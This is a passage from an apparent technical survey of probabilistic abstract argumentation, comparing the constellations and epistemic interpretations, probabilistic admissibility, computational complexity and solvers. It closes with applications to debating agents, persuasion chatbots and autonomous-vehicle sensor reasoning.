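| B alone | 0.09 | {B} |

The acceptance probabilities are 0.91 for A and 0.90 for B. Both are correct even though they sum to 1.81, because the two arguments usually do not conflict. In general, the sum can exceed 1 by at most the probability that both arguments are present without the attack. Here that probability is 0.81, so the sum reaches this limit.

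### Copying one approach into the other

Polberg and colleagues ask whether either the constellations approach or the epistemic approach could replace the other. When only the arguments are uncertain, each approach can reproduce the other's probabilities.

One can copy an agent's beliefs into the constellations approach by assigning the probability the agent gives each set of arguments to the subgraph that contains those arguments and no attacks. Every argument in a graph without attacks is accepted under grounded semantics, so each argument's acceptance probability equals the agent's belief in it. This preserves even the incoherent beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. But the copy omits the attack from B to A wherever the agent accepts both. It therefore represents someone who sees no conflict, although the original agent saw one and held beliefs that did not fit it. Copying avoids this distortion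 only if the agent gives all the probability to conflict-free sets, which contain no attacks to remove.

Copying in the opposite direction gives each set of arguments the probability of the subgraph it forms. This preserves each argument's chance of being present, so the metro example again yields incoherent beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. A modeller who wants coherent beliefs has to copy the acceptance probabilities instead, and then cannot recover the chances of presence. For instance, A would also have an acceptance probability of 0.56 if it had no attackers and a 0.56 chance of being present.

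The copying breaks down once attacks are uncertain as well, even with Polberg and colleagues' separate belief distributions for arguments and attacks. Their counterexample starts from a graph in which A and B attack each other and C attacks B:

- The whole graph has a probability of 0.3.
- The graph without the attack from C to B has a probability of 0.5.
- The graph with only A, B and the attack from A to B has a probability of 0.2.

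Neither belief distribution can represent this alone, because the arguments and the attacks both vary. The two together are not enough either, because they do not specify which attacks occur with which arguments. The same pair of distributions also fits a case in which the one-way attack from A to B occurs only when C is present. Under grounded semantics, A and C are both accepted with probability 0.3 in the original case and 0.5 in the other.

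Some beliefs have no counterpart in the constellations approach either. A listener can be certain that two witnesses contradict each other yet believe neither. But in a possible graph, an attack cannot be present without its attacker, so the attack's total probability cannot exceed the attacker's. Polberg and colleagues therefore conclude that neither approach subsumes the other.

This second half of the result depends on comparing total probabilities. Li, Oren and Norman define an attack's probability given that both of its arguments are present, so it can be 1 however improbable the arguments are. A modeller could use this conditional probability to store the listener's belief about the conflict, unless one of the arguments has a probability of 0. This would keep the number but change its meaning, since the witnesses have certainly spoken and the listener doubts whether they are right.

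### Admissibility for distributions

The conditions of Hunter and Thimm restrict the probabilities of single arguments. Baier, Diller and colleagues, in *Admissibility in Probabilistic Argumentation* (2021), keep the graph fixed but restrict the joint distribution over sets of arguments. They first require that an attacker and its target have zero probability of both holding, which is stronger than coherence. They then look for a probabilistic version of admissibility that agrees with Dung's when there is no uncertainty, so a distribution that gives a single set probability 1 should satisfy it exactly when that set is admissible.

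Five conditions meet this standard. In the table, "holds" means that the argument belongs to the set that occurs.

| Version of admissibility | Requirement, in addition to conflict-freeness |
|---|---|
| Element-wise | Every set with positive probability is admissible |
| Probabilistic | For every B, the chance that some target of B holds is at most the chance that some attacker of B holds |
| Joint-attack | P(A) is at most the chance that the arguments that hold defend A against all its attackers |
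| Minimum | For each attacker B of A, P(A) is at most the chance that some attacker of B holds |
| Weak | If P(A) = 1, then for each attacker B of A, some attacker of B is certain to hold |

The element-wise version is the strictest and coincides with Thimm and colleagues' probabilities on extensions, applied to admissible sets. It implies both the probabilistic and joint-attack versions. Each of those two implies the minimum version, which implies the weak one.

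Suppose that X and Y attack A, that U attacks X, that V attacks Y, and that the sets {A, U} and {V} each have a probability of 0.5. Each of A's attackers is itself attacked by an accepted argument half the time, and A holds half the time, so the distribution passes the minimum and probabilistic tests. But it fails the joint-attack test, because U and V never hold together and A therefore never has a complete defence. A distribution can also pass the joint-attack test and fail the probabilistic one. Suppose that A attacks B, that B attacks both C and D, and that {A, C} and {D} each have a probability of 0.5. C and D each hold as often as their defender A, so the joint-attack test passes. The probabilistic test fails because at least one of C and D always holds, while A holds only half the time.

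The acceptance probabilities from the metro example do badly on these tests. The calculation gives 0.40 to {A, C}, 0.30 to {B}, 0.16 to {A}, 0.10 to {C} and 0.04 to ∅. This distribution is conflict-free, but it fails the minimum test and therefore all the stricter ones. Nothing attacks C, so nothing can defend B against it, and B's probability should be 0 instead of 0.3. A's probability of 0.56 also exceeds the 0.5 of its only defender. The distribution passes the weak test only because no argument has a probability of 1. In the original calculation, B was accepted when C was absent, so it needed no defence. If we treat the graph as fixed, C is always present, and accepting B means accepting an undefended argument.

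Conditions on single arguments can miss failures of defence. Baier and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous vehicle with two cameras and a lidar sensor. The argument for continuing attacks the argument for stopping. Three arguments that there is an obstacle in the road, one from each sensor, attack the argument for continuing. In one distribution, stopping has a probability of 1, continuing has 0, and the obstacle arguments have 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These probabilities are justifiable because the last three sum to 1, which reduces the minimum for continuing to 0. But the obstacle arguments overlap, and the probability that at least one of them holds is only 0.4. The distribution violates even weak admissibility, because the vehicle is certain to stop although there is a 0.6 probability that no obstacle argument holds.

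Baier and colleagues define five versions of completeness in a similar way. All five guarantee foundation, so they rule out any distribution in which an unattacked argument might be missing. The looser versions also allow outcomes that probabilities on complete extensions exclude. In the three-argument cycle, {A}, {B} and {C} can each have a probability of 1/3. None of these sets is admissible, but every argument holds as often as its defender, so the distribution passes both the probabilistic and the joint-attack tests for completeness. Unlike the justifiable value of 0.5 for each argument, these probabilities are safe betting prices, since one ticket on each argument costs 1 in total and pays 1. Whether they describe a good defence is more doubtful, because A's defender is missing from every outcome in which A holds.

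### An epistemic reading with a constellations calculation

*smProbLog* extends the programming language ProbLog to graphs in which arguments attack each other in cycles. Its creators adopt the epistemic interpretation. The number attached to an argument is a "bias", a prior belief that does not depend on the other arguments, and the number on an attack is the belief that accepting the attacker causes the rejection of the target. The program then calculates the beliefs that result when the arguments interact:

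1. It includes or discards each bias and each attack independently, according to their probabilities.
2. For each selection, it finds the stable models. For a graph with only attacks, these correspond to the stable extensions of the selected graph.
3. If a selection has several stable models, it divides the selection's probability equally between them. If there are none, it assigns the probability to a separate "inconsistent" outcome.

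When the attacks are certain, the metro example gives 0.5 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.56 for A, the same values as in the constellations approach. The paper acknowledges that selecting facts resembles selecting subgraphs, but stresses that its language can also express support and attacks by groups of arguments. For ordinary argument graphs, the first two steps are the constellations calculation with stable semantics. The epistemic interpretation changes only what the input and output mean.

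The third step adds an assumption about how to divide probability among stable models. In one of the paper's examples, Diane must choose between two hotels. She will find X too expensive with probability 0.6, which is a reason to stay at Y, and Y noisy with probability 0.7, which is a reason to stay at X. Both complaints arise with probability 0.42, and that case has two stable models, one for each hotel. Dividing the 0.42 equally adds 0.21 to the 0.28 probability that noise is the only complaint, so X gets 0.49. Grounded semantics would give X only 0.28 and leave the 0.42 undecided. Like the uniform function on extensions, the equal division is an assumption about how Diane chooses.

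When no stable model exists, arguments that did not cause the problem are also affected. In another example, someone trusts virologists with probability 0.9, newspapers with probability 0.7 and Facebook with probability 0.3. Their claims about a vaccine form a cycle of three attacks, so trusting all three sources is inconsistent. The probability of trusting all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189. In that case, *smProbLog* counts every statement as inconsistent, including those outside the cycle. The calculated probability of trusting virologists therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.711, although nothing in the example is a reason to distrust them. Grounded semantics would leave only the three claims about the vaccine undecided.

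The results can also violate the epistemic conditions. If A and B both have a bias of 1 and A attacks B with probability 0.6, A keeps its probability of 1 and B gets 0.4. The sum of 1.4 violates even the version of coherence that Polberg and colleagues adapted to uncertain attacks, which applies whenever belief in the attack exceeds 0.5. If A's bias is 0.6 instead, B gets 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so both arguments are above 0.5 and rationality fails too. The paper's defence is that no possible world contains A, B and a working attack between them. This is a good defence of the numbers, because B's probability is exactly the upper limit that Pfeifer and Fermüller derive for an attack of strength 0.6. The violations come from a threshold that treats an attack believed to degree 0.6 as certain.

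*smProbLog* has the advantage of producing a single joint distribution, where the epistemic approach gives ranges. If an agent believes B to degree 0.3, coherence allows any belief in A up to 0.7, whereas *smProbLog* gives exactly 0.56. That precision comes from treating the biases as independent. The language can relax this assumption by letting several arguments depend on one fact, such as trust in the person who puts them forward. Suppose that A and C come from a speaker whom the agent trusts with probability 0.5, and B from another whom the agent trusts with probability 0.6. A and C are then either both present or both absent, so C defends A whenever A is present, and A's probability is 0.5. With independent biases of 0.5 for A and C, it would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35.

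The epistemic interpretation also makes the inputs harder to obtain. Hunter and Thimm ask what an agent believes about an argument after considering everything, including its attackers, whereas a bias is what she believes before considering the attackers. Suppose a passenger has already lowered her belief in the strike argument, B, from 0.6 to 0.3 because of C, and lowered her belief in A to 0.56 because of B. Entering these beliefs as biases applies the attacks a second time, so belief in B falls to 0.15 and belief in A to 0.476, although she has learned nothing new. To avoid this, a modeller would have to ask how convincing she would find each argument if she had never heard the objections to it, which is hard to answer if she heard them all in the same conversation.

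## How hard each kind of evaluation is to compute

The interpretation of P(A) determines what a program has to compute. If arguments may be absent, the program has to add up results over many possible graphs. If the probabilities are beliefs, it has to find probabilities that satisfy a list of conditions. If they are chances of selection, it needs the extensions of a single graph. All three tasks can involve exponentially many sets of arguments, but a program can often avoid listing them when the probabilities are beliefs.

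### Uncertain graphs and counting

A graph with n uncertain arguments has up to 2ⁿ possible subgraphs, and uncertain attacks add more. A program that checked a billion subgraphs a second would need about 13 days for 50 uncertain arguments and 36 years for 60.

Complexity theory studies whether a faster method exists. A problem is polynomial if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check given a solution, such as whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the matching counting questions, such as how many choices make the formula true. FP#P contains whatever a polynomial program could compute if it could get the answer to any #P question in a single step. The hardest problems in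 FP#P are called FP#P-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial method for any of them, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Computing an acceptance probability can amount to counting subgraphs. If the attacks are certain and each of the n arguments has a probability of 0.5, each subgraph has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so the acceptance probability of A is the number of subgraphs in which A is accepted, divided by 2ⁿ.

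Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi (2013), in *On the Complexity of Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation*, studied the probability that a given set is an extension, assuming independence. They found that the problem is either polynomial or FP#P-complete, depending on the semantics. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2018), in *Credulous and skeptical acceptability in probabilistic abstract argumentation*, then showed that the probability of accepting a single argument is FP#P-complete under every semantics they considered, apart from trivial cases. (Sceptical acceptance under admissible semantics is trivial because the empty set is always admissible, so no argument belongs to every admissible set.)

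| Semantics | Probability that a given set is an extension | Probability that an argument is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | polynomial | FP#P-complete |
| Stable | polynomial | FP#P-complete |
| Complete | FP#P-complete | FP#P-complete |
| Grounded | FP#P-complete | FP#P-complete |
| Preferred | FP#P-complete | FP#P-complete |

Admissibility is easy because a program can check each outside argument separately. A set S is admissible if all its members are present, none attacks another, and no outside argument attacks S without S attacking it back. Under independence, these requirements multiply. If there are no possible attacks inside S,

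P(S is admissible) = ∏ P(A) over A in S × ∏ [1 − P(B) × P(B attacks S) × P(S does not attack B)] over B outside S.

*Computing Extensions' Probabilities in Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, 2016) gives an example about a robbery trial. Mary and Marc each have an alibi (A and B), and a witness, Anne, may testify against them (C). Their lawyer thinks that Anne will testify with probability 0.9 and that her testimony is certain to undermine Mary's alibi. Each alibi undermines Anne's testimony with probability 0.4. There are nine possible graphs, but the formula doesn't require listing them. The probability that {A, B} is admissible is 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.676.

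Completeness does not split up in this way. The empty set is complete only if every argument present has an attacker that is also present. Whether B meets this condition depends on which other arguments are present, and they have to meet it too. The empty set is the grounded extension under the same condition, so grounded semantics has the same difficulty.

The lawyer could instead list the possible graphs and give each a probability. In the example, the lawyer lists only four graphs, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The set {A, B} is admissible in the first two, so the probability that it is admissible is 0.4. A program can test whether a set is complete in each listed graph and add up the probabilities of the graphs where it is, in time polynomial in the length of the list. Testing whether a set is preferred is hard even in a single graph. Fazzinga and colleagues show that,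 once arguments and attacks can depend on one another, the difficulty for admissible, stable, complete and grounded semantics ranges from polynomial to FP#P-complete, according to the kind of dependence. So giving up independence does not always make the calculation harder, although a full list of graphs may be exponentially long.

### Why acceptance is harder

In *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach*, Popescu and Wallner distinguish two problems that are both labelled FP#P-complete. Counting the subgraphs in which a given set is a complete extension is #P-complete, even though deciding whether any such subgraph exists takes only polynomial time. Counting the subgraphs in which a given argument is accepted belongs to #·NP, a class thought to be harder, because checking each subgraph requires searching for an extension that contains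 the argument.

Computing the probability that an argument is accepted remains #P-complete when the graph has no cycles, although such a graph is easy to evaluate without probabilities. The problem remains hard because arguments can act as logic gates. Suppose X and Y have no attackers and are each present independently with probability 0.5. Both attack N, and N attacks A. N, A and all the attacks are certain to be present. N is accepted only if X and Y are both absent, so A is accepted if at least one of them is present. A's acceptance probability is therefore 3/4, which is also the fraction of true/false assignments to x and y that satisfy the formula "x or y". Larger graphs of this kind can represent any logical formula, so a fast method for calculating acceptance probabilities could also quickly count the solutions of any formula.

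### Estimating by sampling

Li, Oren and Norman avoided the exact calculation in 2011 by sampling. Their program draws a random subgraph by including each argument and attack with its given probability, evaluates that subgraph with the chosen semantics, and repeats. The estimate is the share of sampled subgraphs that give the result in question. For an error of at most ε with about 95% confidence, the number of samples N must satisfy

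N ≥ 4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4,

where p is the running estimate, adjusted by adding two successes and two failures to the sample. The worst case is p = 0.5, which needs 9,996 samples for an error of 0.01. Halving the error takes about four times as many.

The bound does not depend on the number of arguments, which makes sampling attractive for large graphs. But every sample requires an ordinary evaluation, which is quick for grounded semantics and can be slow for preferred semantics. The error is also absolute, so an error of 0.01 is useless if the true probability is 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001, a tenth of that probability, takes about 400,000 samples. This matters most for the probability that a particular set is an extension, which is often tiny in a large graph.

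In *Efficiently Estimating the Probability of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi use the easy cases to improve the estimate. Every complete extension is admissible, so their method can calculate the exact probability that the set is admissible, estimate how often it is complete by sampling only subgraphs in which it is admissible, and multiply the two results. If the set is admissible with probability 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the sampled part becomes an error of 0.00001 in the answer.

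### Graphs that resemble trees

When no two attackers of an argument depend on a common source, exact acceptance probabilities are easy to calculate one argument at a time, as in the metro example, where 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. This method fails when attackers share a source. Suppose C attacks both B₁ and B₂, both of these attack A, and only C is uncertain, with a probability of 0.5. B₁ and B₂ each have an acceptance probability of 0.5, and treating them as independent gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A. The correct value is 0.5, because C defeats either both attackers or neither.

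If a graph resembles a tree, a program can keep track of the few arguments that connect its parts. A tree decomposition arranges the arguments in overlapping groups, called bags, which form a tree. For each attack, some bag contains both arguments, and the bags that contain any given argument form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the tree-width of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree with at least one attack has a tree-width of 1.

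Popescu and Wallner use such a decomposition to calculate the probability that a given set is a complete extension. Their algorithm starts at the leaves of the tree and builds a table for each bag. Each row records which of the bag's arguments and attacks are present, how the arguments are labelled, which labels are already justified, and the total probability of the matching possibilities lower in the tree. When an argument leaves the bag, the algorithm has processed all its attackers, so it can discard rows with an unjustified label and merge rows that have become identical. Where two branches meet, it multiplies their probabilities and divides by the probability of the shared part, which it would otherwise count twice. The tables can grow exponentially with the size of the bags, but for a fixed tree-width the running time is polynomial in the size of the graph.

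The program was tested on 140 random graphs based on grids with 3 to 7 rows and 5 to 150 columns, with a time limit of 300 seconds per graph. The number of rows limits the tree-width. The table gives the results for the version that uses exact fractions. The last column is for a comparison program that only counts subgraphs, which is an easier task.

| Rows | Most arguments in a graph | Median time for solved graphs | Unsolved, out of 28 | Unsolved by the counting program |
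|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 | 10.4 s | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 600 | 20.1 s | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 750 | 66.5 s | 0 | 23 |
| 6 | 900 | 17.5 s | 8 | 25 |
| 7 | 1,050 | 31.4 s | 8 | 24 |

The program solved every graph with up to five rows, including those with 750 arguments. The median drops at six rows only because it excludes the graphs that ran out of time. A program that went through all subgraphs and extensions solved none of the 140 graphs. The graphs are artificial because there is no standard collection of test cases, and real debates may have a larger tree-width.

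A second version used ordinary floating-point numbers and took about as long. Rounding errors made it return 0 for four graphs whose true answer was positive, and 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for another.

The program does not calculate acceptance probabilities, because one subgraph can have several complete labellings that accept A, and adding up labellings would count that subgraph several times. In the paper's preprint, Popescu and Wallner expect that a similar algorithm could avoid this, but they leave it to future work. They also describe how to drop the independence assumption for related arguments, such as an argument and its subargument, by placing them together in a bag. This can increase the tree-width, so a graph with many dependencies may become too slow to evaluate. Their program still appears to be the most capable published exact solver for uncertain graphs.

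### Beliefs without a joint distribution

Most of the epistemic conditions are linear inequalities, so finding the range of possible beliefs in an argument is a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Written out directly, the program for n arguments has 2ⁿ unknowns, one for the probability of each set of arguments, and researchers had conjectured that no efficient method existed.

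Potyka disproved this for conditions that mention only the probabilities of single arguments. For any list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per argument, some joint distribution has exactly those numbers as its marginals. We can always construct one by treating the arguments as independent. A program can therefore ignore the joint distribution and solve

minimise or maximise xₖ, subject to ∑ cᵢxᵢ ≤ c₀ for each condition and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1,

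where xᵢ is the probability of argument i. Fifty arguments need 50 unknowns instead of about 10¹⁵. Independence serves only to prove that a suitable distribution exists, so the ranges are correct however the arguments are related. Potyka also provides a solver, *ProBabble*, and notes that the simplex algorithm is often faster in practice than methods with a polynomial guarantee, although its own worst case is exponential.

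Justifiability belongs to this fragment, so a program can quickly decide whether some justifiable function gives A a probability of 1. Deciding whether some complete labelling accepts A is NP-complete. The first problem is easier because it allows solutions that don't correspond to any complete labelling. Suppose D and E each attack themselves and both attack B, and B attacks A. The only complete labelling leaves all four arguments undecided. But probabilities of 0.5 for D and E, 0 for B and 1 for A are justifiable, because the probabilities of B's two attackers add up to 1, which allows B to have a probability of 0.

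The shortcut fails once conditions involve pairs of arguments. Potyka gives an example in which A and B always have the same status, B and C always have the same status, and A and C always differ. If each argument has a probability of 0.5, the probabilities for each pair are consistent on their own, but no joint distribution produces all three pairs. Deciding whether a set of linear conditions has a solution is NP-complete if the conditions can contain terms such as p(A ∧ B) or p(A ∨ B). Epistemic graphs use such terms, which makes them more flexible but harder to compute with.

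The rationality condition involves only the probabilities of single arguments, but it is not linear. For each attack, the attacker or its target (or both) must have a probability of at most 0.5. Because of this "or", the set of rational functions need not be convex. Rationality alone is easy to satisfy, for instance by giving every argument a probability of 0. When it is combined with other conditions, however, a program may have to try many ways of choosing which argument in each attack to keep at or below 0.5. Potyka proves that the problem is intractable in general when linear conditions can be joined by "or". Rationality, which Hunter and Thimm prefer as a model of audiences, is therefore less convenient to compute with than the stricter coherence condition.

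Inside the fragment, a program can also find the function with the greatest entropy in polynomial time. That function treats the arguments as independent, so one probability per argument describes it completely, and the probability that several arguments hold together is the product of their individual probabilities. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) extends the approach to changes of belief. The program looks for probabilities that satisfy the conditions and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the old ones. Suppose A attacks B, and an agent who believes A to degree 0.8 and B to degree 0.1 learns that B has a probability of at least 0.7. Under coherence, the closest new beliefs are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

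### Probabilities on extensions

When the probabilities concern which extension people will select, the graph is certain and the hard part is finding its extensions. Thimm and colleagues give results for the uniform function, which makes all extensions equally probable. The results also apply to any function that gives every extension a positive probability, since P(A) is then above 0 exactly when A belongs to some extension, and equal to 1 exactly when A belongs to all of them.

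| Semantics | Is P(A) above 0? | Is P(A) equal to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial | polynomial |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Under complete semantics, checking whether an argument belongs to every extension is easier than checking whether it belongs to at least one. An argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension, which a program can build step by step. Finding a complete extension that contains the argument may require a search.

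The class coNP contains questions whose "no" answers are quick to check. For example, a single stable extension without A shows that P(A) is below 1. (If there are no stable extensions, there is no uniform function, but every argument still counts as sceptically accepted in the standard result.) For preferred semantics, a counterexample is hard to check because we have to rule out every larger admissible set. This places the problem in Π₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than both NP and coNP.

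Finding the exact value of a uniform probability strictly between 0 and 1 requires counting extensions, which these results do not cover. A graph made of ten separate mutual attacks has 20 arguments but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preferred extensions and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete ones. If the modeller has the list of extensions, adding up their probabilities is easy, but the list may be too long to write down.

Fichte, Hecher and Meier published a method in 2019 that uses tree decompositions to count the extensions containing a given argument. *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width* (2025) instead uses clique-width, which can be small even for graphs with many attacks, where tree-width is large. It translates argumentation problems, including counting extensions, into problems about logical formulas while keeping clique-width small. The method assumes that the arguments and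 attacks are certain, so it can help with uniform probabilities on extensions but does not solve the constellations problem.

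## What each interpretation lets an artificial agent do

An agent's task determines which event its probabilities should measure. A debating program needs the chance that its opponent has a particular counterargument, while a self-driving car needs the chance that something is in the road.

### Predicting an opponent's replies

An agent preparing for a debate may know all the arguments on a topic without knowing which ones its opponent has. The constellations approach represents this uncertainty. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes two early opponent models from 2013. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren chose an agent's moves using probabilities for what the opponent seemed to be aware of, and Hadjinikolis and colleagues used past dialogues to predict which arguments an opponent would put forward. A paper on automated planning in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer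 School on Argumentation* (2016) assigns a probability to each set of arguments the opponent might hold.

The agent needs probabilities for whole sets of arguments because its best plan can depend on which replies occur together. Suppose it has two arguments for its goal, wins if either goes unanswered, and thinks the opponent has a reply to each with probability 0.4. If the replies are independent, using both arguments wins with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the opponent would have learned both replies from the same article, it has either both or neither, so the probability of winning is 0.6 and the second argument does not improve the agent's chances.

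The opponent's beliefs matter less here, since a debater can use an argument without believing it.

### Choosing what to say to a listener

A persuader needs to know what the listener believes. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a student who is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking but does not say why. She may think that giving up would make her anxious and cause her to lose too much weight, or that she would eat more and gain too much. An adviser who thinks anxiety is the reason can mention the programme's free yoga classes for stress. The student has probably heard both arguments, so the probability that she knows each one would not help the adviser choose which to address. In *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (2018), a persuasion system can model both what listeners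 know and what they believe.

Hunter has developed such systems since 2015, using the epistemic approach. Each system keeps a probability distribution for the listener's beliefs and updates it during the dialogue. In Hunter's simplest method, as Tang and colleagues implement it, stating an argument moves all probability to outcomes in which that argument holds. Suppose the listener starts with probabilities of 0.2 for {A, B}, 0.3 for {A}, 0.1 for {B} and 0.4 for ∅. After the system states A, {A, B} has 0.3 and {A} has 0.7. The method assumes the listener believes whatever the system says, and it leaves belief in B at 0.3 even if A attacks B.

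Hadoux and colleagues use a more gradual update:

1. If the listener initially believes at least one of A's attackers above 0.5, multiply belief in A by 1 − P(B) for every attacker B.
2. If all of A's attackers end at 0.5 or below, restore part of what A lost. The new belief is a + k(1 − a), where a is the reduced belief and k is the product of 1 − P(B), using the attackers' final probabilities.

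If the chain C → B → A starts with beliefs of 0.7 in C, 0.6 in B and 0.8 in A, the first step reduces belief in A to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and belief in B to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The second step raises belief in A to 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.88, which is higher than the initial 0.8. Hadoux and colleagues intend a restored belief to stay below its original value, and they report 0.71 in an example with the same three numbers. But they get it by also restoring part of the belief in B, which their definition forbids while the listener believes C.

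Their system also models what listeners care about, such as student welfare or the economy. To choose a reply, it simulates 1,000 continuations of the dialogue. It scores each one by multiplying the listener's predicted final belief in the system's goal by a measure of how well the arguments match the listener's concerns.

In a test of the system, each participant argued with a chatbot about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. The chatbot took the opposite view, and the participant chose counterarguments from a menu. One chatbot used the model to tailor its replies, and the other picked them at random from the same argument graphs. Participants rated their opinion on a slider from −3 to 3 before and after the debate.

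| | Tailored replies | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Mean change towards the chatbot's view | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Mean size of change in either direction | 0.308 | 0.321 |
| Dialogues in which the chatbot answered every objection | 83% | 65% |
| Mean change towards the chatbot's view in those dialogues | 0.165 | 0.203 |

The change was statistically significant for the tailored chatbot but not for the random one, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring works better. This is weak evidence, because they tested each chatbot's effect separately instead of testing the difference between the two. The difference is only 0.023 on a six-point scale, and it reverses in the dialogues where the chatbot answered every objection. With the tailored chatbot, 52% of participants moved towards its view and 41% moved away. The trial also cannot separate the effect of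 modelling beliefs from that of modelling concerns.

The results are more relevant to how well Dung's semantics model listeners. When the chatbot answers every objection, grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept its main claim, yet participants' opinions barely changed.

A system can also ask listeners what they think during the dialogue. Tang and colleagues had people discuss with a chatbot whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, and kept data from 184 of 200 recruits. In each round, participants rated their confidence in the chatbot's argument and ranked four views of the venue. The system, *Persona*, assigns probabilities to possible worlds. After each rating, it sets the probability that the argument's premises are true to a value based on that rating. If the premises are true in two of eight equally probable worlds and the new value is 0.67, the probability of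 each of those two worlds rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055.

*Persona* adjusts the ratings for each user's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It predicted the rankings better than two of Hunter's 2015 methods in every round. Its advantage over a version without the adjustment disappeared by the fifth round, and it was no better than that version at predicting which arguments people believed. The simpler of Hunter's two methods ignores the ratings, so some of *Persona*'s advantage over it may come from using people's ratings at all. All these tests compared rankings, so they do not show whether the probabilities were accurate.

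### Acting on sensor reports

A persuader can predict what a listener will do only by knowing the listener's beliefs, true or false, whereas a vehicle has to know whether there really is an obstacle. In the semi-autonomous vehicle of Baier and colleagues, the graph has separate arguments for what each sensor reports and for where an obstacle is, so a modeller can tie the probabilities to the sensors. Because a third of the right camera's view covers the middle of the road, Baier and colleagues make the argument from this camera's report to an obstacle on the right twice as probable as the argument to one in the middle. They also require that, when the camera reports an obstacle, the probability that at least one of these two arguments holds is 0.98 or more. Their program can then calculate, for example, the highest probability of driving on that is consistent with these requirements and a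 chosen version of admissibility.

Baier and colleagues describe the 0.98 as a 2% risk of a false positive. This figure limits the share of obstacle reports that are wrong, which is different from how often the camera reports an obstacle when the road is clear. Suppose there is an obstacle 1% of the time, and the camera always reports it but also gives a false report 2% of the time when the road is clear. Correct reports then occur 1% of the time and false ones 1.98% of the time, so about two thirds of the reports are wrong.

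Confusing two interpretations can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose a vehicle's lidar reports an obstacle at 2 moments in every 1,000, and 30% of its reports are correct. Let O be the argument that there is an obstacle because the lidar reports one. A designer using the constellations approach gives O a probability of 0.002, the chance that it is present at any given moment. If hitting an obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.01. If its software uses 0.002 as that probability, the vehicle won't brake when the lidar reports an obstacle, even though the probability is then 0.3.

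Now the lidar reports an obstacle. If the vehicle treats 0.002 as its degree of belief that there is one, it calculates the expected loss from driving on as 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, which is less than the loss from braking, so it drives on. The probability of an obstacle given the report is 0.3, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the vehicle should brake. The designer's 0.002 was the correct probability that O would be present, but O is now present, so that probability is 1.

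The vehicle could also make the wrong decision with the correct probability. Under the epistemic approach's 0.5 threshold, a belief of 0.3 makes O *out*. A vehicle that ignored every argument labelled *out* would drive on, because the threshold does not depend on the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get these probabilities is to ask people. Hadoux and colleagues had 80 people rate each of 146 arguments about tuition fees, using a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If an argument had the form "X, therefore Y", participants had to consider whether they agreed with X and Y and whether X justified Y. This matches Hunter and Thimm's reading of P(A).

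Participants never saw an argument together with one that attacked it, so that they would judge each argument separately. This suits an update method that starts from how much people believe an argument before considering any attack on it, although participants who already knew the objections had probably taken them into account.

An agent can also learn the attacks by watching how arguments fare. Riveret and Governatori (2016), in *On Learning Attacks in Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation*, assume that it sees repeated debates on the same topic. In each debate, it observes whether every argument is *in*, *out*, *undecided* or absent under grounded semantics, but it does not see the attacks. It can then draw these inferences:

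- If A and B are both *in*, neither attacks the other.
- If A is *in* and B is *undecided*, neither attacks the other.
- If A is *out*, B is *in*, and every other possible attacker of A is *out*, *undecided* or absent, then B attacks A and A does not attack B.
- If A and B are both *undecided*, neither attacks itself, and all their other possible attackers are *out* or absent, then they attack each other.

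Each observation adds 1 to the score of an attack it supports and subtracts 1 from the score of an attack it rules out. The program keeps the attacks with positive scores. In one example, B attacks C, and C and D attack each other. When D is absent, B is *in* and C is *out*, which reveals the attack from B to C. When B is absent, C and D are both *undecided*, which reveals the mutual attack. The program recovers the whole graph after five observations.

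An agent that can choose which arguments appear only needs to see each argument alone and each pair together, which takes n(n + 1)/2 observations for n arguments. It still cannot tell some graphs apart. For example, if A attacks itself and B, no observation can show whether B also attacks A.

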